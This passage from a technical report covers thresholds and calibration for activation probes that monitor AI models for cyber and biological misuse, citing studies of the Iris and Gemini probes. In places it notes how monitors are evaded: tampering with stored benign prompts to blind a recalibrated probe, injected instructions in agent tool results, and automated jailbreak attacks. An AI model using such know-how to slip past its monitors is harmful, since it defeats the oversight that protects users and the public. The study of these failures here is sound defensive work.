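These gains come with worse calibration. If half of all exchanges with a certain opening turn harmful, a calibrated forecast during that opening would be 0.5, but the weighted loss is designed to allow a much lower score. A token's score therefore doesn't estimate the chance that the whole exchange will turn harmful, even on data with the same mix as the training set. That probability has to be fitted afterward, using the final combined score.

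### When a company needs probabilities

A company with one probe and one fixed threshold doesn't need calibrated scores, because only the order of the scores matters. If it applies the base-rate correction to every score and to the threshold, a cut-off of 0.99 becomes about 0.001, and the system flags exactly the same exchanges.

When a system combines two classifiers' scores, the scale of each score matters as well as the ranking it produces. For exchanges that the probe passes on to a second classifier, Cunningham and colleagues compute a final logit as 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 1.3. If the classifier's logits were twice as large, it would rank exchanges the same way, but the result would fall to 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the exchange would no longer be flagged. The combined score need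 not be a true probability, but both scales have to stay as they were when the company chose the weights.

Calibration also affects which cases go to the second classifier. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to send it the cases the probe was least certain about. A calibrated probe would score these near 0.5, but their scores were imperfectly calibrated, so they chose the cases nearest the median score. That was reasonable for test sets split evenly between the two classes. In live traffic the median exchange is almost certainly benign, and McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend the method for deployment.

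Comparing groups of users also requires probabilities. A score of 0.99 from a balanced probe means about a 0.1% chance of misuse in a group where 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, but about 9% where 1 in 1,000 is. Scores on benign exchanges may also differ between groups. Alfano and colleagues found such a difference between user requests and model responses, so they gave each its own threshold and judged a session by how far its scores exceeded them. This equalizes false alarms without estimating probabilities. But a company that wants to weigh the harm of a missed attack against the harm of an interruption needs to estimate how likely each is.

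### Refitting after a model update

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. When the company changes the model, the same text produces different activations, and the old probe may give it a different score.

The size of the problem depends on how the model is changed. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information about harm was usually still there, but in a form that no longer matched the old probes' weights.

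A probe that still ranks exchanges well can start flagging too many or too few of them. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying models with later public versions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

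The two results are compatible because an update can raise harmful and benign scores together. If benign scores followed a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts would sit 2.3 standard deviations above the mean benign score. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would put about 15% of benign prompts over that threshold, but AUROC would stay the same because the ranking would not change. A company that checked only AUROC after an update could therefore interrupt fifteen times as many legitimate users without noticing the cause.

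The false-positive rate is fairly easy to restore. Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the new model and moved the threshold until the probe again flagged 1% of them, which required no new labels. On average, the resulting rates were within 4% of the target. But the stored prompts need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with carefully chosen harmful prompts, the probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts at the new threshold.

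Another repair converts the new model's activations to resemble the old model's, so that the old probe still works on them. In a set of 111 degraded cases, Duan found that this always restored enough of the AUROC to count as a success, but AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim tested two versions of the method. The false-positive rate always missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 with one version, and often did with the other. A company that repairs a probe this way still has to set its threshold again.

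Resetting the threshold with benign prompts does not correct the probabilities for a new model, because they also depend on how the model's activations change the scores of harmful exchanges. A company that has kept labeled examples of benign and harmful exchanges can run them through the new model and refit the calibration without labeling anything new.

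## Choosing the threshold

A company that can turn scores into probabilities still has to decide how likely misuse must be before the system flags an exchange. It can weigh the harm from missed attacks against the harm from false flags, cap the false-positive rate, or minimize a weighted sum of error rates from several test sets. Whichever method it uses, the threshold implies a judgment about how bad a missed attack is relative to a false flag, even if nobody has stated one.

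### Comparing expected costs

Suppose an exchange has a probability p of being misuse. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a benign exchange and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the exchange is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_FP. Letting it through has an expected cost of pC_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

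(1 − p)C_FP < pC_FN

Solving for p gives the cut-off:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, given the probability of each outcome. If a missed attack and a false flag are equally bad, the cut-off is a 50% probability of misuse, which minimizes the total number of mistakes. That is a poor goal when misuse is rare, because if 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a system that never flags anything is right 99.999% of the time. If a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, the cut-off falls to 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%.

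The cut-off probability does not depend on the base rate, but the probe score that corresponds to it does. The table assumes a probe that is well calibrated for a balanced mix of harmful and benign exchanges.

| Cost of a missed attack, in false flags | Flag when the chance of misuse exceeds | Score threshold at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Score threshold at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.99999 |
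| 100 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A threshold of 0.91 appears twice because a hundredfold increase in the harm from a missed attack offsets a hundredfold decrease in the base rate. A company that overestimates its base rate tenfold therefore sets the same threshold as one that overestimates the harm from a missed attack tenfold, and neither could detect its mistake from the threshold alone.

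Elkan recommends training a classifier on data with its original mix of classes, then using the classifier's probability estimates to weigh false alarms against misses. A harm probe's estimates must first be corrected for the base rate. A company can then change how heavily it weighs each kind of error without retraining the probe.

C_FN is the difficult value to estimate. It should represent the harm that a flag would prevent, which may be much less than the harm an attack would do. Most harmful requests probably lead to no attack, and some attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Correct flags can also cost money, for instance if a person reviews each one, and the company should subtract that expense from C_FN.

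### Setting a false-positive budget

Many organizations would rather not put a price on an attack. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for rare classes, note that assigning these costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral" and that experts often cannot supply them. A company can instead decide what share of benign traffic it is willing to flag and accept whatever recall results. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes this choice for activation probes as

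maximize recall(t) subject to false-positive rate(t) ≤ α

where t is the threshold and α is the budget. The solution is the lowest threshold that stays within the budget. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after a method of hypothesis testing that fixes one error rate and minimizes the other.

To set the threshold, engineers rank the scores of known benign exchanges. With 10,000 of them and a budget of 0.1%, they could use the 11th-highest score, so that exactly 10 exchanges exceed it. But the threshold varies slightly from sample to sample, and the true false-positive rate has about a 58% chance of being over budget. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) describes a more cautious way to choose the rank, which keeps the true rate within budget with high probability. For 95% confidence in this example, the engineers would have to use the fifth-highest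 score, which flags only four of the 10,000 exchanges.

A classifier whose scores take few distinct values may be unable to use its full false-alarm budget. Alfano and colleagues allowed each classifier to flag 1% of 3,846 benign validation sessions, or 38 sessions. The Iris probe flagged 38. Kimi K3, which gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, flagged only 23, because many chunks shared the same score and the next lower threshold would have flagged more than 38 sessions.

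A company can set a false-alarm budget without naming a cost ratio, but choosing between two budgets still implies one. Moving from the 1% to the 5% budget raised the share of harmful test sessions that the Iris probe detected from 80.2% to 94.1%, and the share of benign test sessions it flagged from 0.98% to 5.44%. If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million sessions the probe would catch 139 more harmful sessions at the larger budget and flag about 44,600 more benign ones, or roughly 320 more false flags for each additional detection. A company that prefers the larger budget is therefore treating a missed harmful session as at least 320 times as bad as a false flag. If only 1 session in 100,000 is harmful, the figure is about 32,000.

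The false-alarm rate at a given threshold also depends on the benign traffic. At the thresholds for the 5% budget, the Iris probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. It flagged about 19% of benign sessions from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, though that estimate is imprecise because the sample was small. A company that promises to flag no more than 5% of benign sessions should therefore specify what kind of sessions the promise covers.

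Thresholds can miss their target false-alarm rates even when the benign data look similar. Gao used the AgentDojo benchmark to test whether probes could predict when an AI agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in tool results. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. Thresholds intended to raise false alarms in 10% of cases raised them in 18.7% and 20.0%.

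Meeting a false-alarm budget does not ensure useful recall. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 such cases, and therefore considers the data insufficient.

A company that runs several detectors needs one budget for their combined decision. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, seven detectors with a budget of 10% each would together have sent 47% of cases to review, so the paper set the budget on the combined score. Separate probes for cyber and biological misuse raise the same problem, because a false flag from either probe can lose a user an answer even when each probe is within its own limit.

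Another option is to cap the error rate on the rare class, as Feng and colleagues do. For a harm probe, this means fixing the share of attacks it may miss and accepting the false alarms that result. This suits a first-stage classifier whose flags only trigger another check. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for one such classifier to catch the vast majority of known red-team attacks, but for the stage that blocks users, they limit how often it flags ordinary conversations.

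### Weighting error rates in the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues needed a threshold for Google's Gemini probes that balanced several kinds of error. They chose the threshold that minimized

Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here errorᵢ is the error rate on dataset i, and wᵢ is that dataset's weight. The error rate is the share missed for datasets of attacks, and the share flagged for hard negatives and for ordinary prompts unrelated to cyberattacks. The weights are 5 for attacks, 2 for hard negatives and 50 for ordinary prompts, so flagging 1% of ordinary prompts counts as much as missing 10% of attacks or flagging 25% of hard negatives.

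Kramár and colleagues explain that attacks are very rare (they write "true negatives", apparently by mistake) and that they wanted almost no flags on ordinary prompts. They accepted occasional flags on hard negatives.

The weights apply to error rates, and each mistake raises a small group's rate more than a large group's, so the low weight on hard negatives does not necessarily make a security professional's time count for less. If hard negatives made up 1% of benign traffic, weights of 2 for hard negatives and 50 for ordinary prompts would make a flagged hard negative count about four times as much as a flagged ordinary prompt. It would count for less only if hard negatives made up more than about 4% of benign traffic.

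The hard-negative weight of 2 did not affect the threshold. According to the paper's list of datasets, the validation data contained only short attacks and short ordinary prompts, so only the weights of 5 and 50 affected the threshold. Kramár and colleagues used the weight of 2 only in the overall test score for comparing classifiers. They therefore chose the threshold without checking how many benign security requests it would flag.

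### What changed when misses counted for less

An earlier version of the formula gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. Kramár and colleagues found that the lower weight appeared to reduce false positives but led to "extremely high false negative rates", so they increased it. The table gives the test results with each weight for the probe they selected for further experiments, which uses attention within 10-token windows.

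| Error on the test set | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

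The higher weight roughly halved the share of short attacks that the probe missed, but it more than tripled the share of short benign prompts flagged, both ordinary and security-related (hard negatives). Per 1,000 prompts of each kind, the system caught about 81 more short attacks and wrongly flagged about 5 more ordinary prompts and about 47 more hard negatives. Most of the added false alarms per request therefore fell on people with legitimate security questions.

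The threshold may not explain the whole difference. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the validation data, so changing the error weights could have changed which version they kept. The ordinary prompts in the short test set were also all related to coding, while none of those in the validation data were.

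The weights also affected which classifier looked best. With a weight of 5 on misses, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier, had a lower overall test error than the selected probe, 2.04% against 2.64%. With a weight of 1, the probe came out ahead, 0.88% against 1.32%. Flash had no adjustable threshold and made the same mistakes in both comparisons. (The fall in the probe's score from 2.64% to 0.88% does not mean that it improved, since the second score counts each miss for less.)

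Kramár and colleagues sometimes used other formulas that set strict limits on false-positive rates, but found the sudden jumps in the score confusing. With a limit of 1%, for example, a probe that flagged 0.99% of ordinary prompts would pass and one that flagged 1.01% would fail, though users would hardly notice the difference.

Early in the project, a search for better probe designs using an automated system called AlphaEvolve scored each design by its worst weighted error. The weight was 200 for flagging ordinary prompts and 4 for missing attacks. Under that rule, flagging 0.5% of ordinary prompts was as bad as missing 25% of attacks, and a design's score improved only if its worst error did.

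### What the weights imply

Weights on error rates look like costs, but they have to be combined with the base rate before they say anything about individual mistakes. Consider one dataset of attacks with weight 5 and one of benign prompts with weight 50. In N live exchanges with base rate π, one additional missed attack raises the miss rate by 1/(πN), and one additional false flag raises the false-positive rate by 1/((1 − π)N). Multiplying each by its weight and dividing gives the value of one missed attack in false flags:

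(5/50) × (1 − π)/π

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, this is about 10,000. It would be about 2,000 if misses had a weight of 1. The calculation simplifies by dividing all traffic into two kinds and assuming that the test prompts resemble live ones. Kramár and colleagues do not present their weights as estimates of how bad each kind of error is.

The same weights produced a very different trade-off in the validation data, which contained 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 attacks. One missed attack in that data counted as much as about 1.7 false flags. Engineers who looked only at those counts might conclude that the formula weighted the two mistakes almost equally.

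The test results fit the calculation. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 increased the false-positive rate on short ordinary prompts by about 0.49 percentage points and lowered the miss rate on short attacks by 8.13 points. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about 6,000 extra false flags for each extra attack caught. The higher weight is worthwhile if a missed attack is as bad as 10,000 false flags, but not if it is as bad as 2,000.

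The additional detections come with those 6,000 false flags. The average is much lower, at about 770 false flags for every attack the probe would catch with the weight of 5. A company that looked only at the average would underestimate how many false flags came with its last few detections. As a threshold is lowered, each further detection usually brings more false flags, because the easiest attacks to recognize already score above it.

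Keeping the weights fixed also means that if attacks become ten times rarer, each missed attack counts for ten times as many false flags as before, although it does the same harm. A company may not want this. With weights of 50 and 5, an exchange is always flagged when its score is at least ten times as typical of attacks as of benign prompts. Someone who assigns the same harm to each missed attack, however rare attacks are, would raise the threshold as they became rarer.

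### When low precision is justified

For the most serious harms, the expected-cost rule can justify a system in which nearly every flag is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 missed requests about biological weapons contributes to an attack that causes $1 billion of damage. Each miss then has an expected cost of $100,000. If a false flag costs a user $5 worth of time, a miss is 20,000 times as costly, so the system should flag any exchange with more than a 0.005% chance of misuse. At that threshold, stopping one harmful request would justify taking a few minutes from each of 20,000 biologists.

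The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1 in 10,000 figure, and nobody knows the true value. If it is 1 in a million, the expected cost of a miss is $1,000 and the cut-off rises a hundredfold, to 0.5%. The figure should also count only attacks that the flag would prevent. Considering severity alone could justify almost any number of interruptions, because one can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh them.

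The cost of a false alarm is also largely guesswork. Gao cites false reviews and blocks as the reason for having a false-alarm budget but does not measure their costs. Kramár and colleagues changed a weight because the resulting miss rates looked too high. That is a reasonable way to discover one's preferences, but it doesn't show what the additional flags cost users. The $5 above could be far too low for a security team that loses access while responding to a break-in.

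Feng and colleagues describe one workaround, which gives a mistake on the common class a weight of 1 and a mistake on the rare class a weight equal to the ratio of the class sizes. For misuse at 1 in 100,000, a missed attack would count as much as 99,999 false flags, ten times the value implied by the Gemini weights. A well-calibrated probe trained on balanced data would then flag everything that scored above 0.5. The rule is easy to apply, but it bases the seriousness of an attack on its rarity, so it would give a nuisance the same weight as an equally rare catastrophe.

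The formula treats every false flag as equally harmful, whoever receives it, so even good estimates of the average harm would leave out how interruptions accumulate. A penetration tester who loses ten answers in a day may abandon the tool, while ten people who each lose one may barely notice. A limit on the average false-positive rate also ignores this difference. Gao points out that a company could instead apply the limit to each group separately, provided that it has enough data on each one.

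### Who should decide

Engineers can measure how many more false flags come with each additional detection. Deciding how many to accept means weighing other people's interests, and technical skill gives no special authority to do that. Specialists in cybersecurity or biology can estimate what harm a model's answer might enable, and people who work with customers can estimate how badly an interruption affects them. Someone still has to weigh a small change in the risk of an epidemic against thousands of delayed experiments, and a senior manager who is accountable for the result is better placed to do that than whoever tunes the classifier.

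A drawback of letting the company alone decide is that it bears only part of the harm from a missed attack or a false alarm. The victims of an attack are mostly outsiders, and a blocked researcher can lose weeks of work while the company loses a subscription fee. The company could set the threshold too low because it fears a scandal, or too high because it fears losing customers. Even if it estimates its own losses accurately, its values for C_FP and C_FN may leave out losses to everyone else.

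Publishing the operating point would let outsiders challenge that estimate. They would need the recall, the false-positive rates on both ordinary and dual-use traffic, and the cost ratio or budget used to choose the threshold. Kramár and colleagues published two sets of weights with results for each, so a reader can work out what the change improved and what it made worse. Readers can't do this with the GPT-5.6 system card, which omits the false-positive rate. Publishing these rates would help an attacker little, since they do not reveal which requests score below the threshold.

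### Matching the threshold to the consequence

C_FP depends on what happens to the user after a flag, so one probe can need several thresholds. Suppose wrongly blocking an answer does 100 units of harm, wrongly suspending an account does 10,000, and missing an attack does 1,000,000. If every flag blocks an answer, the system should flag exchanges with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, this corresponds to a score threshold of 0.91 for a well-calibrated probe trained on balanced data. If every flag suspends an account, the chance of misuse should exceed about 1%, which raises the score threshold to 0.999.

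Now suppose that a flag pauses the answer while a second classifier checks it. The second classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the benign exchanges it receives and catches 90% of the harmful ones. A false flag from the probe then does 2 units of harm on average, 1 from the pause and 1 from the 1% chance of a block, which does 100. Flagging an attack prevents, on average, 90% of the harm of missing it, or 900,000 units. The probe should therefore flag anything with more than about a 1 in 450,000 chance of misuse, which lowers its score threshold from 0.91 to about 0.18. Including the cost of running the second classifier would raise the threshold.

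A threshold that was right for one response to a flag can therefore be badly wrong for another. If the company dropped the second check and began blocking every exchange that scored above 0.18, each false flag would do users 50 times as much harm, even though the probe's false-positive rate would be the same. The harm also varies between users, which is one argument for giving verified professionals their own threshold.

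## Measuring error at very low false-positive rates

A company that wants to flag only 0.05% of benign exchanges has to measure a mistake that happens in about one in 2,000 of them. AUROC is almost useless for measuring mistakes this rare, and many test sets contain too few benign examples to count them.

### Why a high AUROC can hide poor recall

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a probe's recall against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probe's average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. A company that can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% uses only the first thousandth of that range, where a probe could catch no misuse and still have an AUROC of 0.999.

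The table compares two invented probes, both with an AUROC of 0.95. Their benign scores follow the same bell curve. Probe A's harmful scores have the same spread as its benign scores, while probe B's harmful scores have twice that spread and a higher average than probe A's.

| False-positive rate | Recall of probe A | Recall of probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 97% |
| 5% | 75% | 85% |
| 1% | 50% | 75% |
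| 0.1% | 22% | 62% |
| 0.05% | 17% | 58% |

Probe A makes up for its poor recall at low rates by doing slightly better at rates no company would accept.

Gao found a similar gap in real monitors. On the MUP dataset, a monitor that combined activations with observable features had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of harmful cases at a 5% false-positive budget and 74% at 10%. Gao had required at least 80% at both. Adding the activations raised recall at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points over the observable features alone. On a second dataset, LASR, an activation monitor with a less cautious threshold reached 81% recall at the 10% budget, but its actual false-positive rate was 11.4%, which exceeded the budget.

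### Metrics for low false-positive rates

The most direct remedy is to report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Researchers adopted this measure for membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) criticized earlier evaluations for using false-positive rates between 3% and 40%, and recommended reporting recall at rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%. One established attack had 0% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, which is worse than random guessing.

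Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can also reveal weaknesses that AUROC understates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes transferred from one language model to another. On BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, recall at a 10% false-positive rate was 82.0% for probes used on their original model and 55.4% for transferred ones, a larger gap than in AUROC. A 10% rate is still far too high for a probe that screens all of a company's traffic.

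A single point on the curve doesn't show performance at nearby thresholds, so *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* also recommends plotting the whole curve with a logarithmic axis for the false-positive rate, as does *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026). Rates below 0.1% take up two fifths of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.001% to 100%, but only a thousandth of a linear axis. A logarithmic axis cannot show a rate of zero, and the left end of the curve depends on very few examples. With 3,454 benign sessions, a single flag gives a rate of 0.03%, the lowest above zero that a test can record.

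Partial AUROC summarizes only the low end of the curve. *LeakBoost* (2026), another work on membership inference, reports it alongside recall at fixed rates because an average over a range is more stable than one point. Alfano and colleagues use a standardized version:

partial AUROC = ½ × (1 + (A − α²/2)/(α − α²/2))

Here α is the highest false-positive rate included, and A is the area under the curve between 0 and α. Random guessing gives an area of α²/2 and a perfect classifier gives α, which the formula rescales to 0.5 and 1. With α at 10%, a probe with 80% recall throughout the range would have an area of 0.08 and a partial AUROC of 0.895.

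Partial AUROC also gives little weight to very low false-positive rates, though more than full AUROC does. When it covers rates up to 10%, the rates below 0.1% make up only a hundredth of the range. A company that limits its false-positive rate to 0.05% still needs to know the recall at that rate.

### How many benign examples a test needs

Suppose a probe flags none of n benign examples. If its true false-positive rate were f, the chance of that result would be (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% at this confidence level therefore takes about 6,000 benign examples with no flags.

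A good probe can easily fail this test. If its true rate were 0.025%, half the limit, it would flag 1.5 of the 6,000 examples on average and would have a 78% chance of flagging at least one. A test that allows one flag needs about 9,500 examples to support the same claim, and a test that allows two needs about 12,600. The company should choose the number of examples in advance, because adding examples until the result looks good makes it easier for a bad probe to pass.

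Estimating a false-positive rate takes far more data than showing that it is below a limit. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of false flags in the test. With k false flags, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√k of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 false flags. At a rate of 0.05%, a probe would need to score about 190,000 benign examples to produce that many.

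| False-positive rate | Examples needed to show the rate is lower, with no flags | Examples needed to estimate it within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 9.6 million |

These figures assume independent examples, but chunks from one session tend to resemble each other, as do sessions from one project. Alfano and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related conversations and measuring how much the results varied. Their test set has 91,585 benign chunks, of which the Iris probe flagged 10.83% at one setting, with a standard error of 0.63 percentage points. If the chunks had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.10 points. The 91,585 chunks therefore estimate this rate about as precisely as 2,400 independent ones would.

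Recall is easier to measure than a very low false-positive rate because it is usually a large percentage. Alfano and colleagues estimated a session recall of 94.1% from 2,828 harmful sessions, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points.

### The Iris Cyber Probe study

In their November 2026 study of the Iris probe, Alfano and colleagues held the thresholds fixed while changing the traffic, which makes the study unusually useful for studying thresholds. They trained the probe on 52,387 conversations containing just over a million labeled chunks, set its thresholds on 6,390 other conversations, and tested it on another 6,282. Of the test conversations, 3,277 came from deployment data, 2,145 from a synthetic campaign, and 860 from the vendors Gray Swan and Handshake. The median test conversation was about 19,000 tokens long.

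A language model produced the synthetic sessions by playing a user who tried to get an AI agent to pursue a cyber objective. The simulated user could follow up on partial progress, return to an earlier point or change the results of the agent's tool calls. Some sessions ran in real software environments, while in others a language model generated the tool results.

A language model labeled each chunk separately, so it could label a request as harmful and the refusal of that request as harmless in the same session. The labeling process called the model several times per chunk, which made it more thorough than the single-call text classifiers that the study compared with the probe.

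The table shows what the probe did at the thresholds meant to flag at most 1% and at most 5% of benign validation sessions.

| Result for the Iris probe | 1% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, main test | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmful sessions caught, main test | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Benign chunks flagged, main test | 1.59% | 10.83% |
| Benign sessions flagged, main test | 0.98% | 5.44% |
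| Ordinary coding sessions flagged, SWE-chat | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Harmful security requests caught, CyberSecEval | 67.6% | 78.7% |
| Benign security requests flagged, CyberSecEval | 2.00% | 5.73% |

At the 5% setting, the probe flagged a larger share of benign chunks than of benign sessions because it often flagged benign chunks in harmful sessions. About half of the benign chunks came from harmful sessions, and the probe flagged 21.0% of those chunks, compared with 0.80% of chunks in wholly benign sessions. Nearly all the false flags on chunks therefore occurred in sessions that also contained misuse.

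Session recall can also count flags that came too late or landed on the wrong text. At the 5% setting, the first flag fell within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful sessions. It came later in 795 and earlier in 279, and the probe never flagged the other 168. A late flag may still stop an attack that takes many steps, but it can't stop one that needs only a single answer.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts against Reflection AI's model. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged all but 87 of the successful attempts by the end of the response. But at least one success went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors the attacker tried to elicit. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could see which attempts were blocked might do better.

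### Where text classifiers did better

The study compared the probe with three language models used as text classifiers: GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. For whole sessions, the gap was much smaller, 94.1% to 92.6%, with similar false-positive rates. The probe was mainly better at finding where in a session the harm occurred, which matters if a company wants to stop a particular response. A company that reviews every session with at least one flag would do almost as well with Kimi K3 at that setting. At the 1% setting, however, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%.

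The detectors' ranking changed on CyberSecEval, which Alfano and colleagues used to test isolated requests. They paired 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques with 750 benign security requests. The Iris probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962, but all three text classifiers had a higher partial AUROC than the probe for false-positive rates up to 10%. DeepSeek's partial AUROC was 0.893, which corresponds to an average recall of about 80% over that range, and the probe's was 0.867, which corresponds to about 75%.

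At the 1% setting, the text classifier GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% of the harmful requests and flagged 0.27% of the benign ones, while the probe caught 67.6% and flagged 2.00%. A company that can tolerate very few false alarms might prefer the text classifier despite its lower recall. However, the 0.27% is only two requests, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek each flagged one. One flag in 750 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.003% to 0.7%, so the test cannot show which of the three text classifiers raises the fewest false alarms.

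The text classifiers also flagged fewer of the 3,217 benign coding sessions in SWE-chat than the probe did. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none at either setting, while the Iris probe flagged three at the 1% setting and 18 at the 5% setting. The comparison is not exact, because the text classifiers scored whole sessions with separate thresholds and the probe scored every token. Alfano and colleagues caution that a classifier with zero flags could still have false positives, and give an upper limit of 0.12% for the true rate. (The rule of 3/n gives 0.09%, because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.) SWE-chat is therefore too small to show that any of these classifiers has a false-positive rate of 0.05% or less.

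### One threshold, many false-positive rates

At the 1% setting, the probe flagged 0.21% of benign synthetic sessions, 1.32% of benign deployment sessions and 3.61% of benign sessions from Handshake, which supplied cyber-related conversations. The Handshake rate is about 40 times the rate on ordinary coding sessions at the same thresholds. Recall ranged from 92.1% on the synthetic sessions to 72.7% on the deployment data.

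A company's overall false-positive rate therefore depends on who uses its product. Suppose that 95% of benign sessions resemble SWE-chat and 5% resemble Handshake's. At the 5% setting, the probe would flag about 53 coding sessions and 48 security sessions in every 10,000 benign sessions, an overall rate of 1.0%. Security sessions would make up 5% of the total but nearly half of the false flags. If their share doubled, the overall rate would rise to about 1.5% without any change to the probe.

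With separate published rates for ordinary work and security work, another company could do the same calculation for its own mix of users.

### What a flag rate leaves out

The flag rate in a company's logs includes both correct flags and false alarms. It equals πr + (1 − π)f, where π is the base rate of misuse, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, so many combinations of misuse and error give the same flag rate. Suppose two companies each flag 0.05% of exchanges, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported in production, and both probes have 90% recall. At the first company, 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, so the false-positive rate is about 0.049% and precision is 1.8%. At the second, 1 in 2,500 is harmful, so the false-positive rate is about 0.014% and precision is 72%.

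Changes in the flag rate are just as ambiguous. A rise from 0.05% to 0.08% could mean attackers have started a campaign, a model update has shifted the scores, or a security firm has bought a thousand subscriptions. Users who rephrase a blocked request and try again can also turn one misunderstanding into several flags. Someone has to read some of the exchanges to find the cause.

### Estimating precision and recall by review

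Estimating precision takes fairly little work because reviewers only need to read a sample of the flagged exchanges. Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges and flags 5,000. Reviewers read a random 400 of the flagged exchanges and judge 8 to be harmful. The estimated precision is 2%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 4%. At 2%, about 100 of the 5,000 flags were correct and 4,900 were false alarms, which gives a false-positive rate of about 0.049%.

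Estimating recall also requires knowing how many attacks the probe missed. If reviewers read 10,000 of the 9,995,000 unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful, the share of unflagged exchanges that are attacks could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 3,000 missed attacks. If 100 flags were correct, recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. To show that the probe missed no more than 100 attacks, and so caught at least half, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged exchanges and find no attacks.

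Reviewers can sample more heavily where misses are more likely. Suppose 50,000 exchanges scored just below the threshold. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of them and found four harmful ones, each harmful one would represent 25 in the full group, for an estimate of 100 missed exchanges. This takes much less work than reading 300,000 exchanges, but it leaves out attacks that scored far below the threshold. In a random sample of 10,000 from the remaining 9,945,000 exchanges, a single harmful one would add about 995 to the estimate.

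Another classifier can help choose which exchanges to read. If it reads text, it may find attacks that a probe scores low, provided the two do not make the same mistakes. OpenAI describes a method called LASER that combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating. Reading only the most suspicious conversations could uncover missed attacks but would not show how many there were. To estimate recall, a company would have to give every exchange some chance of selection and record that chance so that it could weight the results correctly.

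### When label errors exceed the probe's errors

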